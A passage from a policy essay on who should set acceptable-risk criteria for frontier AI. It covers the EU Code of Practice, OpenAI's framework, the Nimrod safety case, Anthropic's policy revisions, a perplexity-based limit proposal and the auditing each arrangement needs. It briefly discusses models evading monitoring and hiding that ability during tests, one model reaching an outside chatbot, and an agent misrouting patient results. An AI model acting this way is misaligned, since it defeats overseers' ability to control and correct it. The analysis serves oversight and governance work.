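Suppose a tier begins when a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The company thinks its testers may have missed 10 percentage points of the model's ability, and expects new tools to add another 5 within six months. It should apply a safety margin of 15 points and treat the model as having reached the tier at 35%.

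The code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide this themselves but must fix their criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. A company may still update its criteria if it records the change and the reason.

The timing also favours the company. It must complete its general framework at least two weeks before release and then has five working days to send it to the AI Office, which could leave officials about a week to read a new one. The report on the model is due by the day of release. The full version can follow up to 15 working days later if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends its main justification without delay. Nobody outside the company has to approve the release, though the European Commission can step in afterwards.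 According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

### How OpenAI filled in the blanks

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly as a public summary of its answers to the code.

| What the code requires | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
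| Risk tiers | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control; none for manipulation |
| Acceptance criteria | Remaining risk must be "within acceptable levels", but OpenAI gives no level |
| Safety margin | One example: OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule that out |
| Decision to proceed | OpenAI decides, informed by its internal Safety Advisory Group |
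| Outside views | OpenAI "may" consult experts |
| Oversight in the EU | The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary |

The cyber tiers are specific enough for an outsider to dispute. The tiers for loss of control are weaker, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. A model reaches the highest tier when monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is evading human control. Testers could tell a model to hide something and see whether they catch it, but a model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability during the test. This tier is therefore probably not measurable in the sense the code requires.

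Manipulation is a clearer gap. The code requires tiers for the risks it names, including manipulation, so OpenAI can't rely on monitoring after release instead of tiers. The full framework OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain more than the public summary.

The acceptance criteria are the most serious weakness. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but does not specify what result would exceed them. It could therefore reach any decision about a particular model and still have followed its document. The code allows this because it requires a justification but not a number. The criterion would constrain OpenAI only if the AI Office rejected a justification as inadequate.

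### The Nimrod, which was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation of the loss, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems presented the work as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports properly. Haddon-Cave concluded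 that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

The ministry operated the aircraft, paid for the safety case and regulated its own airworthiness, so nobody with authority gained anything by finding a fault. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness regulator, which the ministry set up in 2010. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of reassurance, but the ministry later rejected this proposal.

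The Nimrod is only one example, and its unusually long operating record made it easier for the people who wrote its safety case to be complacent. An AI developer with a three-month-old model has no such record, but it may have a launch date and staff who have spent a year making the model safe and believe they succeeded. If the same people also decide what "acceptable" means, they can fit the definition to the results without intending to deceive anyone.

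### When a rival's progress changes the rule

A developer can change its own criterion, as Anthropic did. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and it also introduced regular risk reports and provisions for external review.

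Anthropic's main reason is that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. Suppose two companies each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If the more careful one stops, the other takes the lead and adds 2.5 points, so the total rises from 2 points to 2.5. The total would fall to zero if both stopped. Each company can honestly conclude that it should not stop alone, so both continue.

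Critics objected to the loss of a firm commitment. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that set off alarms. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected such complaints but replied that the promise had never been absolute. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly answers the charge of a broken promise, but it also means that the earlier commitment was weaker than many readers thought.

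The argument about competitors may well be correct, but it depends entirely on the 2.5 points, an estimate of what a rival would do if Anthropic had stopped. Nobody can check that figure, and Anthropic, which produces it, benefits if it is high. Anthropic's reasoning is also about whether to continue, not about whether its model is safe, and a safety case should keep these questions apart. If the risk is above the limit, the developer should say so, and then argue separately that stopping would be worse. HSE's scheme allows for this argument, since an intolerable risk can continue for exceptional reasons, but the limit does not constrain a company that decides alone that its own reasons are exceptional.

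Anthropic also soon replaced version 3.0. It lists three later versions, the last effective on 26 May 2026, for a total of four versions in 13 weeks.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

If no company will stop alone, they could all agree on where to stop. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

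OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had described the measure shortly before in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, equivalent to giving the right token a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40%. At about 0.76, or 47%, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to go below a certain value until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

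The form of this proposal is good because it combines a number with a stated condition for moving beyond it, which OpenAI's ban on live internet access lacked. It could also reduce the competitive pressure behind Anthropic's change. The number itself is less satisfactory, and Pachocki admits several problems with it. A model can become much more capable by reasoning at length before it answers, which does not lower its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit while its product improved greatly. The published figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, which other companies don't have.

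Differences in how models divide up text would distort the comparison further. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one splits it into 250 tokens with an average score of 0.8 and the other into 200 tokens with an average of 1.0. Both totals are 200, but only the first model's average is below a limit of 0.9, so the two models would be judged differently. Assessors can fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters in the passage, if every developer agrees to do so.

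The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes perplexity as one useful measure among several in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing development but prefers it to computing power, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. For now, the proposal describes what a criterion might look like but not who would decide.

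### Discretion or an outside rule

Developers have good arguments for setting their own criteria. They know their models best and can act at once. OpenAI paused frontier training in September, without a regulator's order, after a model reached an outside chatbot. Rules written into law can also go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years.

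However, the company that sets the criterion also pays to meet it. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn $2 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage to other people. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion and the release looks profitable. The expected damage to other people is $5 billion. Even honest managers who estimate the risk correctly would choose a limit that is too loose for the public.

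The people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it. A patient can refuse an operation but can't opt out of the risk that hackers attack the country's hospitals. When British ministers judged the risk at Canvey Island to be just tolerable, residents who disagreed could vote against them, but nobody outside OpenAI can vote on the levels of risk it calls acceptable. The company's policy chief accepts much of this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory national requirements in the United States. He wants the requirements to apply only to the handful of companies with the most capable models and to be based on what those models can do, so someone would still have to decide how much harm is too much.

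The developers' arguments are about how to measure and control a model. They are much less convincing on how much harm other people should have to accept, because knowing how a model works gives a company no special insight into that. A public body should therefore decide which outcomes are unacceptable and how much risk of them to allow, even if its first attempt is crude. Developers should propose the tests, capability tiers and safeguards, which they can revise every few months without changing what counts as failure.

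### What an auditor would need

Each arrangement depends on somebody being able to check the company's work.

| Who sets the criterion | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| A regulator | Incident records from all developers, to choose a sensible level; its own tests of unreleased models; the power to stop training or release |
| The company, subject to a regulator's judgement | The whole safety case and its evidence before the decision; time to read them; the power to refuse or set conditions |
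| The company alone | An auditor it cannot dismiss for bad news; access to logs and old versions of the policy; the right to publish |

A shared limit on perplexity would also require an auditor to run every company's model on text that no company had seen, because a model can score well on text it has memorised.

The European code provides some of this access. A company must normally give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released model, to the model's written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days. But this access is for monitoring after release, so the findings may come too late to affect the decision.

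Access is also of little use without enough staff. The code's lead drafters supported a call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. With 15 companies to supervise, that would be fewer than seven people per company, judging arguments from developers that can offer far higher salaries. The drafters recommended higher pay and faster hiring, as at Britain's AISI, and a protected channel for whistleblowers. In the United States, Lehane endorsed two Californian bills that had passed the legislature by September. One would designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would set independence rules for AI auditors. Independence is not sufficient, however. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems on paper but approved work it had not properly read. Auditors should have to record which evidence they examined and what they tried to refute.

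### Who may change the hospital's limits

The hospital is in a similar position to the developers. It saves money when the agent works, and it wrote the clauses that define failure. It could add one about the clauses themselves:

> The hospital may tighten any limit or prohibition at once, but only a panel may loosen one. Patients must hold at least half of the panel's seats, and nobody on it may work for the hospital or the supplier. The panel may not loosen a limit in the six months after that limit is breached, or on the grounds that another hospital accepts more risk. The panel chooses an auditor, who may read any log, test the version in use and publish the findings.

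Suppose the agent sends six patients' results to the wrong people in one year, one more than the privacy limit allows. Managers might then argue that ten would have been a more realistic limit. They may be right, but to raise the limit they would have to wait six months and persuade people whose records are at stake.

The auditor can't read all of the million tasks each month. Checking 1,000 of them at random, at three minutes each, would take 50 hours. A fault that affected one task in 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of appearing in any month's sample and a 70% chance of appearing within a year. The auditor would do better to spend most of those hours on the tasks where a fault could do the most harm, such as label edits and messages about chest pain, and to choose those tasks without telling the supplier.
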